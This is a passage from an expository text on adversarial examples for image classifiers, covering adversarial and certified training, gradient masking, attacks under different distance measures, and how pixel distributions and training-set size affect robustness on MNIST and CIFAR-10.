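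For photographs, the evidence so far that changes can alter people's labels comes from budgets larger than the customary L∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. They also cite work in which L∞ changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and changes of 32/255 blended one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which may already require a model to give wrong answers.

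### Whether perturbations sway human judgement

A person who labels an altered photograph correctly may still respond slightly to the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial examples can mislead people as well as networks, although Sharif and colleagues note that the perturbations were larger than usual. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested how both large and small perturbations affect people.

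In their first experiment, 38 people saw each photograph briefly, followed by a high-contrast pattern that cut off further viewing. They then chose between the true class and the class that the attack aimed at, such as dog and cat. The budget was 32/255. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks. People made more errors with the real attack than with the control, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 4 to 9 percentage points.

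The perturbation might have covered the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues retested the cat and dog pictures without a time limit, errors were still higher with the real attack (13.5% against 8.9%). They accept that covering could explain some of the original effect.

Their later experiments avoid this problem. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, attacks had pushed the two versions towards different wrong classes, such as sheep and chair, and the class named in the question alternated between these two. A general loss of image quality would affect both versions, so it could not explain why people's choices changed with the class named. Each of the three experiments had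 nearly 400 participants. Their choices agreed with the networks' classifications more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, and the effect grew with the budget.

The effect is real but small. People chose the version that the attack favoured about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and only when the question gave them no other basis for choosing. The same kind of perturbation makes networks change their label. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which would fit the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real information about classes. People give these patterns far less weight than the visible object.

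Earlier studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can anticipate the labels that networks give to many kinds of adversarial image, including handwritten digits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When its experiments controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Many of the images in these studies were obviously altered or showed no natural object, so people could work out a machine's likely answer without seeing the image that way themselves. The side-by-side experiments make such guessing harder because their perturbations are faint and both pictures show the same object.

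## Training a robust digit classifier

The most successful way to make a digit classifier robust is to attack it while it learns and train it on the results. This is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a single formula:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and a perturbation δ is allowed if it stays within the budget. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, and the outer minimum is over weights, since training tries to keep this worst loss low on average. If an image's worst loss is below 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can fool it on that image.

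### One training step

Finding the inner maximum exactly is impractical for most networks, so Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate it. For MNIST, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights, a random start, 40 steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.3.
3. Keep the altered images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
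4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

One random start per image is enough because each image appears many times during training, with a new start each time. The 40 attack steps make each update take about 41 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Step 3 holds the perturbation fixed, even though the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, a small step against the gradient at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLUs have kinks and PGD may stop at a lower local maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

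One such step can be computed by hand for the four-pixel model from earlier. FGSM at ε = 0.1 changed its image to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6), which lowered the score to −0.3 and raised the loss to 0.85. The gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is −0.57 times the altered image. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights change from (2, −1, 3, −2) to about (2.14, −0.86, 3.11, −1.83), and the constant changes from −0.8 to −0.51. The altered image now scores 0.28, so the model classifies it correctly. The sum of the weights' absolute values, which determines how far an L∞ attacker can shift the score, falls from 8 to 7.94. The same step on the unaltered image would have raised it to 8.04.

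For a linear model, the worst score within the budget is the ordinary score minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adversarial training therefore resembles L1 weight decay, which adds that sum to the loss as a penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the penalty in adversarial training can fade once the model classifies an image by a large enough margin, while the weight decay penalty remains. When they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network for MNIST, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on the training images, whereas adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on such networks.

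In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) argue for L2 weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. They trained the linear classifier for 3s and 7s with this penalty, using the average 3 minus the average 7 as its starting weights. This reduced the error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 99% to 59%, but raised the error rate on unaltered digits from 1.6% to 4%. An extreme L1 penalty reduced the error rate under attack to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues warn that a single score like this is weak evidence of how robust a model is in general.

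### Training on one-step examples

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner problem because it needs only one extra gradient. They trained on the average of the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the FGSM versions as the network changed. At ε = 0.25, this lowered a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training also lowered a larger maxout network's error rate on ordinary digits, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

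The network's confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%. FGSM examples made for the original network had a 19.6% error rate on the new one, slightly higher than the rate for examples made for the new network itself. When a transferred attack causes more errors than a white-box attack, it is one sign of gradient masking.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens. A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by making FGSM a poor attack. In the second case, the loss curves so sharply near each training image that the gradient there points in a direction unhelpful to the attack. FGSM then produces harmless perturbations, so the loss on them stays low and training does not correct the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that even undefended models classify these examples easily.

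They trained several MNIST networks on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 and measured their error rates under three attacks. One attack uses the same total budget as FGSM but takes a small random step before computing the gradient, which moves the image out of the sharply curved area.

| Network trained with FGSM | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Best transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
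| B*, convolutional | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional, tanh units | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

A random step alone increases the number of errors five- to ninefold for networks A, B* and C, which look almost fully robust in the first column. Network D is closer to linear, so FGSM remained a better attack on it. Randomly blanking input pixels during training mostly prevented the problem in another version of B*.

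Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network being trained can't weaken those examples. The highest error rate that transferred attacks caused in network A fell from 10.8% to 6.6%. This defends against black-box attackers, but Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that it stops white-box ones.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, show most clearly that FGSM training fails against PGD. The wide network in these results has ten times as many filters in its layers as the standard one.

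| CIFAR-10 network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both networks trained with FGSM classify attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. An attack can make the task easier only if the perturbation reveals the correct label. FGSM computes the perturbation from that label, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking. Tramèr and colleagues avoided label leaking by computing the perturbation from the network's own prediction, but their networks still developed masked gradients.

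One-step training can work when the perturbation budget is small. The loss is then often close to linear throughout the allowed region, so FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem when training the robust MNIST network from the earlier attack tests. Its accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack at ε = 0.3. Their best CIFAR-10 network, shown in the last row of the table, was trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255. The attack lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on digits and 41.5 on photographs, even though the allowed perturbation was about a tenth as large for photographs. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

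The MNIST network is robust only up to about ε = 0.3, the perturbation budget it was trained on. Its accuracy drops sharply soon after that, much as the accuracy of Durgule's clothing networks did beyond their training budgets.

Robust training also needs a larger network. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each training image, rather than just the images themselves, and this may require a much more complicated boundary. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label.

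On CIFAR-10, the wider network gained 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images but only 2.1 points under PGD attack. At this scale, the extra width mostly recovered ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training.

### What the robust network learned

The MNIST network is small enough for people to inspect its weights. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. A filter normally combines a 5×5 patch of neighbouring pixels, but each of these three had a single nonzero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time. Its output is

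ReLU(αx − β),

where x is the pixel's brightness and α and β are learned constants. The output is zero until x exceeds β/α and then rises in a straight line. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the digit, each with a different threshold.

If α = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A blank background pixel has x = 0, and an attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise it to at most 0.3. The filter outputs ReLU(−1) = 0 before the attack and ReLU(−0.4) = 0 after it, so the change has no effect on the rest of the network. A full ink pixel has x = 1, and the attacker can lower it to 0.7. The output then falls from 1 to 0.4, so the filter doubles the size of the change.

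The filter is still a good defence because digits are mostly background. The average brightness of an MNIST pixel is 0.13, equivalent to about 100 fully inked pixels out of 784. The filter removes most of the pixels that an attacker could use, which reduces n in the formula εmn. Later layers could protect the inked pixels as well by subtracting one thresholded copy of the image from another. For example, ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6) is 0 for every pixel below 0.4 and 0.2 for every pixel above 0.6, so an attacker who stays within the budget can't change its output at blank or fully inked pixels.

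The output layer had changed too. Two robust networks, trained from different random weights, learned similar, very uneven constants for the ten digits. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack, so the networks learned to predict them less readily.

They also tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with a simpler change, binarising the input to an ordinary convolutional network by setting each pixel to 0 or 1. In an average MNIST image, only 6% of the pixels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so an attack with ε = 0.3 can change at most about 47 of the 784 binarised pixels. An iterative version of FGSM raised the error rate to at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% for Mądry and colleagues' network under their strongest attack. Binarisation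 protects ink as well as background, which may be why it worked when the hand-built features did not.

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) later binarised the input of an ordinary network too, but tested it with more attacks and got a less favourable result. Its accuracy fell to 64% at ε = 0.3, compared with 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network, although the median perturbation needed to fool each network was the same, 0.34. Binarisation therefore provides much but not all of the L∞ robustness that adversarial training does on digits. It works because the dig­its' pixels are nearly binary, unlike those of photographs.

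### Attacks outside the L∞ budget

Both approaches are much less robust to other kinds of change. Tramèr and colleagues rotated digits by 20 degrees, which alone caused less than 5% error, and then attacked them within the usual L∞ limit. The binarised network and Mądry and colleagues' network were each right only 65% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50%.

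Schott and colleagues tested the same robust network with many L∞, L2 and L0 attacks. For each image and distance, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The table gives the accuracy that remains when perturbations are limited to a fixed size for each distance. The last two rows show their own models.

| Model | No attack | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
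| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, binarised input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Mądry and colleagues' network is the weakest of all under L0 attacks. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half of the digits, while fooling the ordinary network as often takes nine. Schott and colleagues write that the L2 perturbations that fool it are as small as those that fool undefended networks. That is nearly true of the medians (1.4 and 1.1), but when perturbations are limited to an L2 size of 1.5, the robust network still gets four times as many digits right.

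Mądry and colleagues had reported good L2 robustness for this network, with a median distance above 5, because they tested it with PGD. In Schott and colleagues' experiments, gradient-based L2 attacks also left its accuracy at 88% or higher. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions and no gradients, reduced accuracy to 37%.

The threshold filters can explain this difference. In the example above, the filter's output for a background pixel stays at zero until the pixel reaches 0.5, so its gradient is also zero. This doesn't distort the evaluation under an L∞ budget of 0.3, because no allowed change to that pixel has any effect. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can turn two background pixels into full ink, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. These changes affect the network, but the gradient at the original image doesn't reflect their effect. The filter therefore masks gradients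 under L2 and L0, even though the robustness it provides under L∞ is real.

Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until a model classified it as a particular digit with at least 90% confidence. This worked on both the ordinary network and Mądry and colleagues' network, although people could not recognise a digit in the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues' network had high L∞ robustness but had not learned what a digit looks like.

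### Classifying by reconstruction

Schott and colleagues' own model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), tries to learn exactly that. It contains ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each includes a generator, which turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image of that digit. To classify an image x, the model searches for the code with which each generator G reproduces x best, and gives digit c the score

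the maximum over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ].

The penalty is larger for unusual codes, and σ is a constant. The search tries 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The model chooses the digit with the highest score. If none of the generators can reproduce the image well, the model gives all ten digits similar probabilities, so it doesn't assign high confidence to noise.

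A small perturbation can change these scores only slightly. Suppose an image lies at an L2 distance of 2 from the closest generated 3 and 5 from the closest generated 8. Moving the image by a distance d brings it at most d closer to the 8s and at most d further from the 3s. If we ignore the penalties, 8 can score better than 3 only when 5 − d is less than 2 + d, so no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change the label from 3 to 8.

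Schott and colleagues used a more careful version of this argument to calculate that the smallest L2 perturbation that makes ABS misclassify an image averages at least 0.69 in length. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko had guaranteed 0.48. The ABS guarantee assumes that the search found the closest generated image, which Schott and colleagues consider likely but do not prove. Their best attacks needed a median distance of 2.3, and many of the successful images looked to people like something between two digits.

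The model is robust under L2 and L0 but not under L∞, where its accuracy falls to 8%. A change of 0.3 in every pixel has an L2 length of 8.4, far larger than the changes its scores are robust to. Binary ABS, which first binarises the image, solves this problem but loses half of its L2 robustness, probably because a pixel just below the cut-off needs only a tiny change to flip from 0 to 1.

Which model is more robust under L∞ depends on the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues' network does better than Binary ABS at 0.3 but worse at 0.35, and its median adversarial perturbation is smaller, at 0.34 compared with 0.44. Later, in the invariance experiments described above, Binary ABS often made the mistake of keeping the original label on digits that had been changed enough for people to see them as different ones.

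Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search step makes gradients hard to compute, which might have given their models an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used attacks that don't need gradients and designed an ABS-specific attack that moves an image towards the best reconstruction from another class. The model also scales badly. It needs a separate autoencoder and search for every class, and in a preliminary test on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs it was only 54% accurate.

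### Training against several distances at once

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, returned to adversarial training with an ordinary convolutional network. They wanted the network to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3, L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 10. Changing a pixel from black to white has an L1 length of 1, so the L1 limit covers any change to ten pixels.

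The simplest approach is to run a separate PGD attack for each of the three distances and train on the most harmful result, or on all three. Maini and colleagues instead combine the distances within one attack, called multi steepest descent. Each step computes a move suited to each distance, projects each result into the corresponding budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. They tested each network on 1,000 digits, using attacks with and without gradients, and counted a digit as correct under "all" only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

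| Training attack | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| L2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| L1 only | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Most harmful of the three | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| All three together | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

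The network trained by multi steepest descent, which protects against more kinds of attack, is correct on 62.7% of digits under L∞ attacks, while the network trained only for L∞ is correct on 90.3%. But under the full set of attacks, the L∞ network is correct on only 3.7% of digits.

The two simpler methods looked more robust than they were when Maini and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks. Nearly all the networks they trained kept more than 50% accuracy under those attacks, and most of the further loss in accuracy came from a gradient-free attack. That attack adds black and white specks to an image until the network misclassifies it, then restores as many of the original pixels as it can while the image is still misclassified.

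Maini and colleagues found that networks with more threshold filters in their first layers were more vulnerable to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks. Multi steepest descent produced fewer such filters. The link between filters and vulnerability is a correlation across a handful of networks, but it is consistent with the filter's formula. L1 and L2 PGD attacks also fail to get past the thresholds during training, so the network gets few examples that would train it not to rely on them.

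Multi steepest descent was also more reliable. About 40% of its training runs exceeded 50% accuracy in a quick test against four attacks, while only a tenth of runs with the method that trains on the most harmful result exceeded 40%. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% accuracy against all attacks, compared with 15.6% for training on L∞ alone.

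### Certified training

A better attack could still lower any of these accuracies, as happened with the L2 results. Certified training aims for high certified accuracy, which no future attack can reduce. It minimizes an upper bound on the worst possible loss instead of the loss found by PGD, which may be too low.

The simplest such calculation is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Consider a network with two pixels, two ReLU neurons and one score:

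- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- s = h₁ − 0.5h₂

The network predicts class A if s is positive. For the image (0.8, 0.2), h₁ = 0.6, h₂ = 0.5 and s = 0.35. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The first pixel lies in [0.7, 0.9] and the second in [0.1, 0.3].
2. h₁ is smallest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, so it lies in [0.4, 0.8]. In the same way, h₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
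3. The score is at least 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.05.

Since 0.05 is positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The image counts towards certified accuracy if A is its correct class.

The true minimum is 0.15. The calculated bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.9. At ε = 0.15, the intervals become [0.3, 0.9] for h₁ and [0.2, 0.8] for h₂, and the bound on the score falls to −0.1. The true minimum is still 0.05, so the image is safe, but the method can't prove it. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

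Certified training computes the loss from the pessimistic score, here −0.1, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If it changed the weight of h₂ from −0.5 to −0.35, the bound would rise to 0.3 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.02 and the image would be certified. The network therefore learns to be both robust and easy to verify. Threshold filters help with both on digits. If a background pixel can take any value between 0 and 0.3, ReLU(2x − 1) is always 0, so the first layer removes the uncertainty about that pixel.

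Because the interval bounds are pessimistic, training also penalises the network for perturbations that no attacker could produce. This pushes it towards smaller weights and simpler functions than robustness requires. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that reducing this excess regularisation is crucial, especially for large perturbation budgets. It also reports that more neurons output zero in certified networks, which fits the interval calculation because a neuron that stays at zero adds no uncertainty.

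Published papers on these methods used different training schedules and verification methods, and often tuned their settings poorly. When *CTBENCH* trained and verified every method the same way, with careful tuning, almost all of them beat their own published results, and much of the claimed advantage of recent methods over older ones disappeared. The certified networks also made many of the same mistakes, so some images seem to be hard for all of these methods.

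Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) explains this approach for students. Suppose moving the image by an L2 distance d never moves the list of class scores by more than L × d, and the highest score leads the next one by m. Then no perturbation shorter than m/(2L) can change the label. With L = 1 and a lead of 3, the network is safe up to a distance of 1.5. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful. Networks built from layers with L no greater than 1 avoid this problem.

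Few-pixel attacks, which were so effective against the L∞-trained digit network, need a different calculation. If an attacker may change any four pixels to any value, every pixel's interval becomes [0, 1], so interval propagation has to allow for all possible images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, use the limit on the number of pixels directly. Changing t pixels can lower a linear score by at most the sum of the t largest reductions that single pixels can cause. In the original four-pixel model, setting each pixel alone to its most harmful value lowers the score by 1.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.0 respectively. An attacker who may change two pixels can therefore lower it by at most 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7.

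Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended this rule to bounds for whole networks and built it into an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks. On the verifier's hardest tests, with networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the extended rule made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

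## How the data affects robustness

PGD training made Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network far more robust than their CIFAR-10 network, even though the perturbations allowed on MNIST were about ten times as large. CIFAR-10 images differ from MNIST digits in many ways, including their colour, cluttered backgrounds, more varied objects and far more intermediate pixel values. The number of input values per image doesn't explain the gap, because the gap remained when Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images to match CIFAR-10. Several groups have tried to find out which of the other differences matter by changing them one at a time.

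### Changing only the pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made digits more like photographs and vice versa. To smooth a digit, they averaged each pixel with the square of pixels around it, then kept the brighter of the original and averaged values. This keeps the ink at full brightness and adds a grey halo around each stroke. With a 3×3 square, a black pixel becomes 0.33 if three of the nine pixels are fully inked.

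For CIFAR-10 they did the opposite and pushed each colour value x towards 0 or 1:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

A saturation level of p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels increase the contrast, and an infinite level binarises the image. At p = 16, for example, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. Levels below 2 pull pixel values towards mid-grey.

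Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and attacked images from the same version. The table gives some of their results, with ε = 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs.

| Version | Ordinary training, no attack | PGD training, no attack | PGD training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
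| MNIST, smoothed 5×5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed 8×8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The attacks were fairly short (40 steps on digits, 10 on photographs), so the last column probably overstates robustness somewhat, but the trend is still clear. Going from binarised to heavily smoothed digits hardly changes ordinary accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 15 points. Going from original to level-16 photographs lowers ordinary accuracy by 2 points and raises robust accuracy by 36.

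Within each collection, all versions have the same labels, number of images and inputs, network and training settings. Only the pixel values differ, so they must cause the change in robustness. This is unsurprising for fully binarised images, since thresholding at 0.5 removes any change smaller than that. The intermediate versions are more informative, because they still contain greys and an ordinary network classifies them about as well as the originals.

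In the level-16 row, PGD training gives 79.9% accuracy without an attack, thirteen points below ordinary training and almost the same as on fully binarised photographs. The network has probably learned to ignore the remaining differences between shades, which an attacker could alter, and to rely on whether each value is dark or light.

These results do not make saturation a defence for ordinary photographs, because the attacker in these tests changes the image after saturation. An attacker who could change the original photograph first would push pixel values across the middle of the range, and saturation would magnify those changes.

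Milder changes to the data also affect robustness. Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, which is roughly what changing the camera exposure would do. The accuracy of normally trained networks stayed almost the same, but the accuracy of PGD-trained networks varied widely, both with and without an attack. A robustness score therefore depends partly on how the images were photographed and processed.

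### Two explanations that fall short

There is a theoretical reason why ordinary accuracy can stay the same while robustness changes. If a transformation of the images is reversible, the best possible classifier can undo it and make no more errors than before. But the transformation can move images closer to the boundary between classes. Ding and colleagues give an example with images spread evenly over the cube of possible pixel values. If the class depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can change a perfect classifier's answer for 20% of images. A reversible transformation can turn this into a problem where the class depends on whether the average of all pixels is above 0.5. With 784 pixels, the same budget then changes the answer for at least 96.8% of images. (In both problems the true class changes as well, so these are not adversarial examples in the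 strict sense.)

The smaller volume of allowed perturbations around nearly binary images does not explain why models are more robust on them. A mid-grey pixel can move by ε in both directions, but a black or white one can move in only one. In a fully binary image, this halves the range of each of the 784 pixels, so the volume shrinks by a factor of 2⁷⁸⁴. Ding and colleagues let PGD push pixels below 0 and above 1, which gives every image the same volume, and the attack did not become more successful.

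The distance between classes, which is greater in nearly binary images, does not fully explain the differences in robustness. Robust accuracy tended to rise and fall with this distance. But when Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and binarised digits until their classes were as close together as those of smoothed digits, robust accuracy still differed between the three versions. At one such distance, it was 89.6% for smoothed digits, 94.9% for lower-contrast original digits and 98.5% for lower-contrast binarised digits.

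The gap between ink and background fits these figures better. In that last version, black is 0.105 and white is 0.895. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise black to 0.405 and lower white to 0.595, so a cut-off at 0.5 still separates them. Smoothing creates grey pixels on both sides of any cut-off, so no cut-off can protect them all. Ding and colleagues don't claim to have a full explanation.

A clean gap also makes it easier to train a small network to be robust. A PGD-trained network with an eighth of the usual number of filters reached 94.5% robust accuracy on binarised digits, 87.1% on the originals and 71.7% on the most heavily smoothed ones. The gap makes certification easier as well. Ding and colleagues used a method by Wong and Kolter to prove robustness at ε = 0.3 for 97.0% of binarised test digits, compared with 62.3% of the originals.

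### Why robust learning can need more images

On the original CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' PGD-trained network correctly classified 90.3% of attacked training images but only 43.2% of attacked test images. This gap suggests that 50,000 training images were too few for the network to learn to resist attacks reliably on new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this can happen even in very simple problems.

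Their Gaussian model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and images of d pixels, which may take any value. Both classes share a hidden pattern θ of length √d, so a typical entry of θ is about +1 or −1. Each image is y · θ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one training image is enough for ordinary learning. A linear classifier whose weights are that image multiplied by its label has, with high probability, an error rate of at most 1%.

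Robust learning takes more. Schmidt and colleagues proved two bounds for an L∞ budget ε:

- Suppose ε lies between ¼ · d^(−1/4) and ¼. If the classifier uses the average of n training images as its weights, again multiplied by their labels, its robust error is at most 1% with high probability once n reaches a constant times ε²√d.
- Suppose σ equals a certain constant times d^(1/4), and the entries of θ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. If n is below another constant times ε²√d / log d, then any learning method whatsoever has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically a coin toss.

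The two bounds nearly meet, so the number of images needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d.

Extra training images make a classifier more robust by reducing the noise in its weights. In an example with 10,000 pixels, a pattern of +1s and −1s, and noise with σ = 5, a classifier built from one training image gives new images a score that averages about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost never wrong. But each weight is the correct +1 or −1 plus noise of standard deviation 5, which makes the average absolute weight 4.07. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000 ≈ 10,200, enough to fool the classifier on about half of all images. If the classifier averages 100 training images, the noise in each weight shrinks to 0.5 and the average absolute weight to about 1. The attacker can then lower the score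 by only about 2,500 and almost never succeeds.

The noise in the weights mostly cancels on a new image but adds up under attack, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The second bound shows that no method can avoid this problem with the same few images. The proof needs only one fixed perturbation per class, so an attacker could use these perturbations without knowing anything about the particular classifier.

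### Why a threshold removes the need

The second model, the Bernoulli model, is closer to MNIST. Every pixel and every entry of the hidden pattern θ is +1 or −1. Each pixel of an image agrees with y · θ with probability ½ + τ, so at τ = 0.1, 60% of the pixels agree on average. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training image is again enough for an error rate of at most 1%.

Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when τ equals a constant times d^(−1/4) and ε is below 3τ, the number needed grows at least as fast as ε²d / log d. This is even worse than in the Gaussian model, where it grows with √d.

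But a classifier avoids this problem if it first turns every pixel of 0 or more into +1 and every other pixel into −1. An attacker with ε below 1 can't move a +1 below 0 or a −1 up to 0, so the threshold restores the original image exactly. One training image is then enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Black and white are 2 apart on this scale, so ε = 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

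A threshold can't do this in the Gaussian model, because the pixel values are spread continuously around any cut-off and a small change pushes many of them across it. So two problems can be equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense but need very different amounts of data to learn robustly.

Real photographs don't follow the Gaussian model, and Schmidt and colleagues mention reasons its lower bound might not apply to them. Photographs may have less noise than in the model. A learning method may also start with useful assumptions about images, whereas the bound applies to methods that must work for any pattern θ.

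### Fewer training images on three collections

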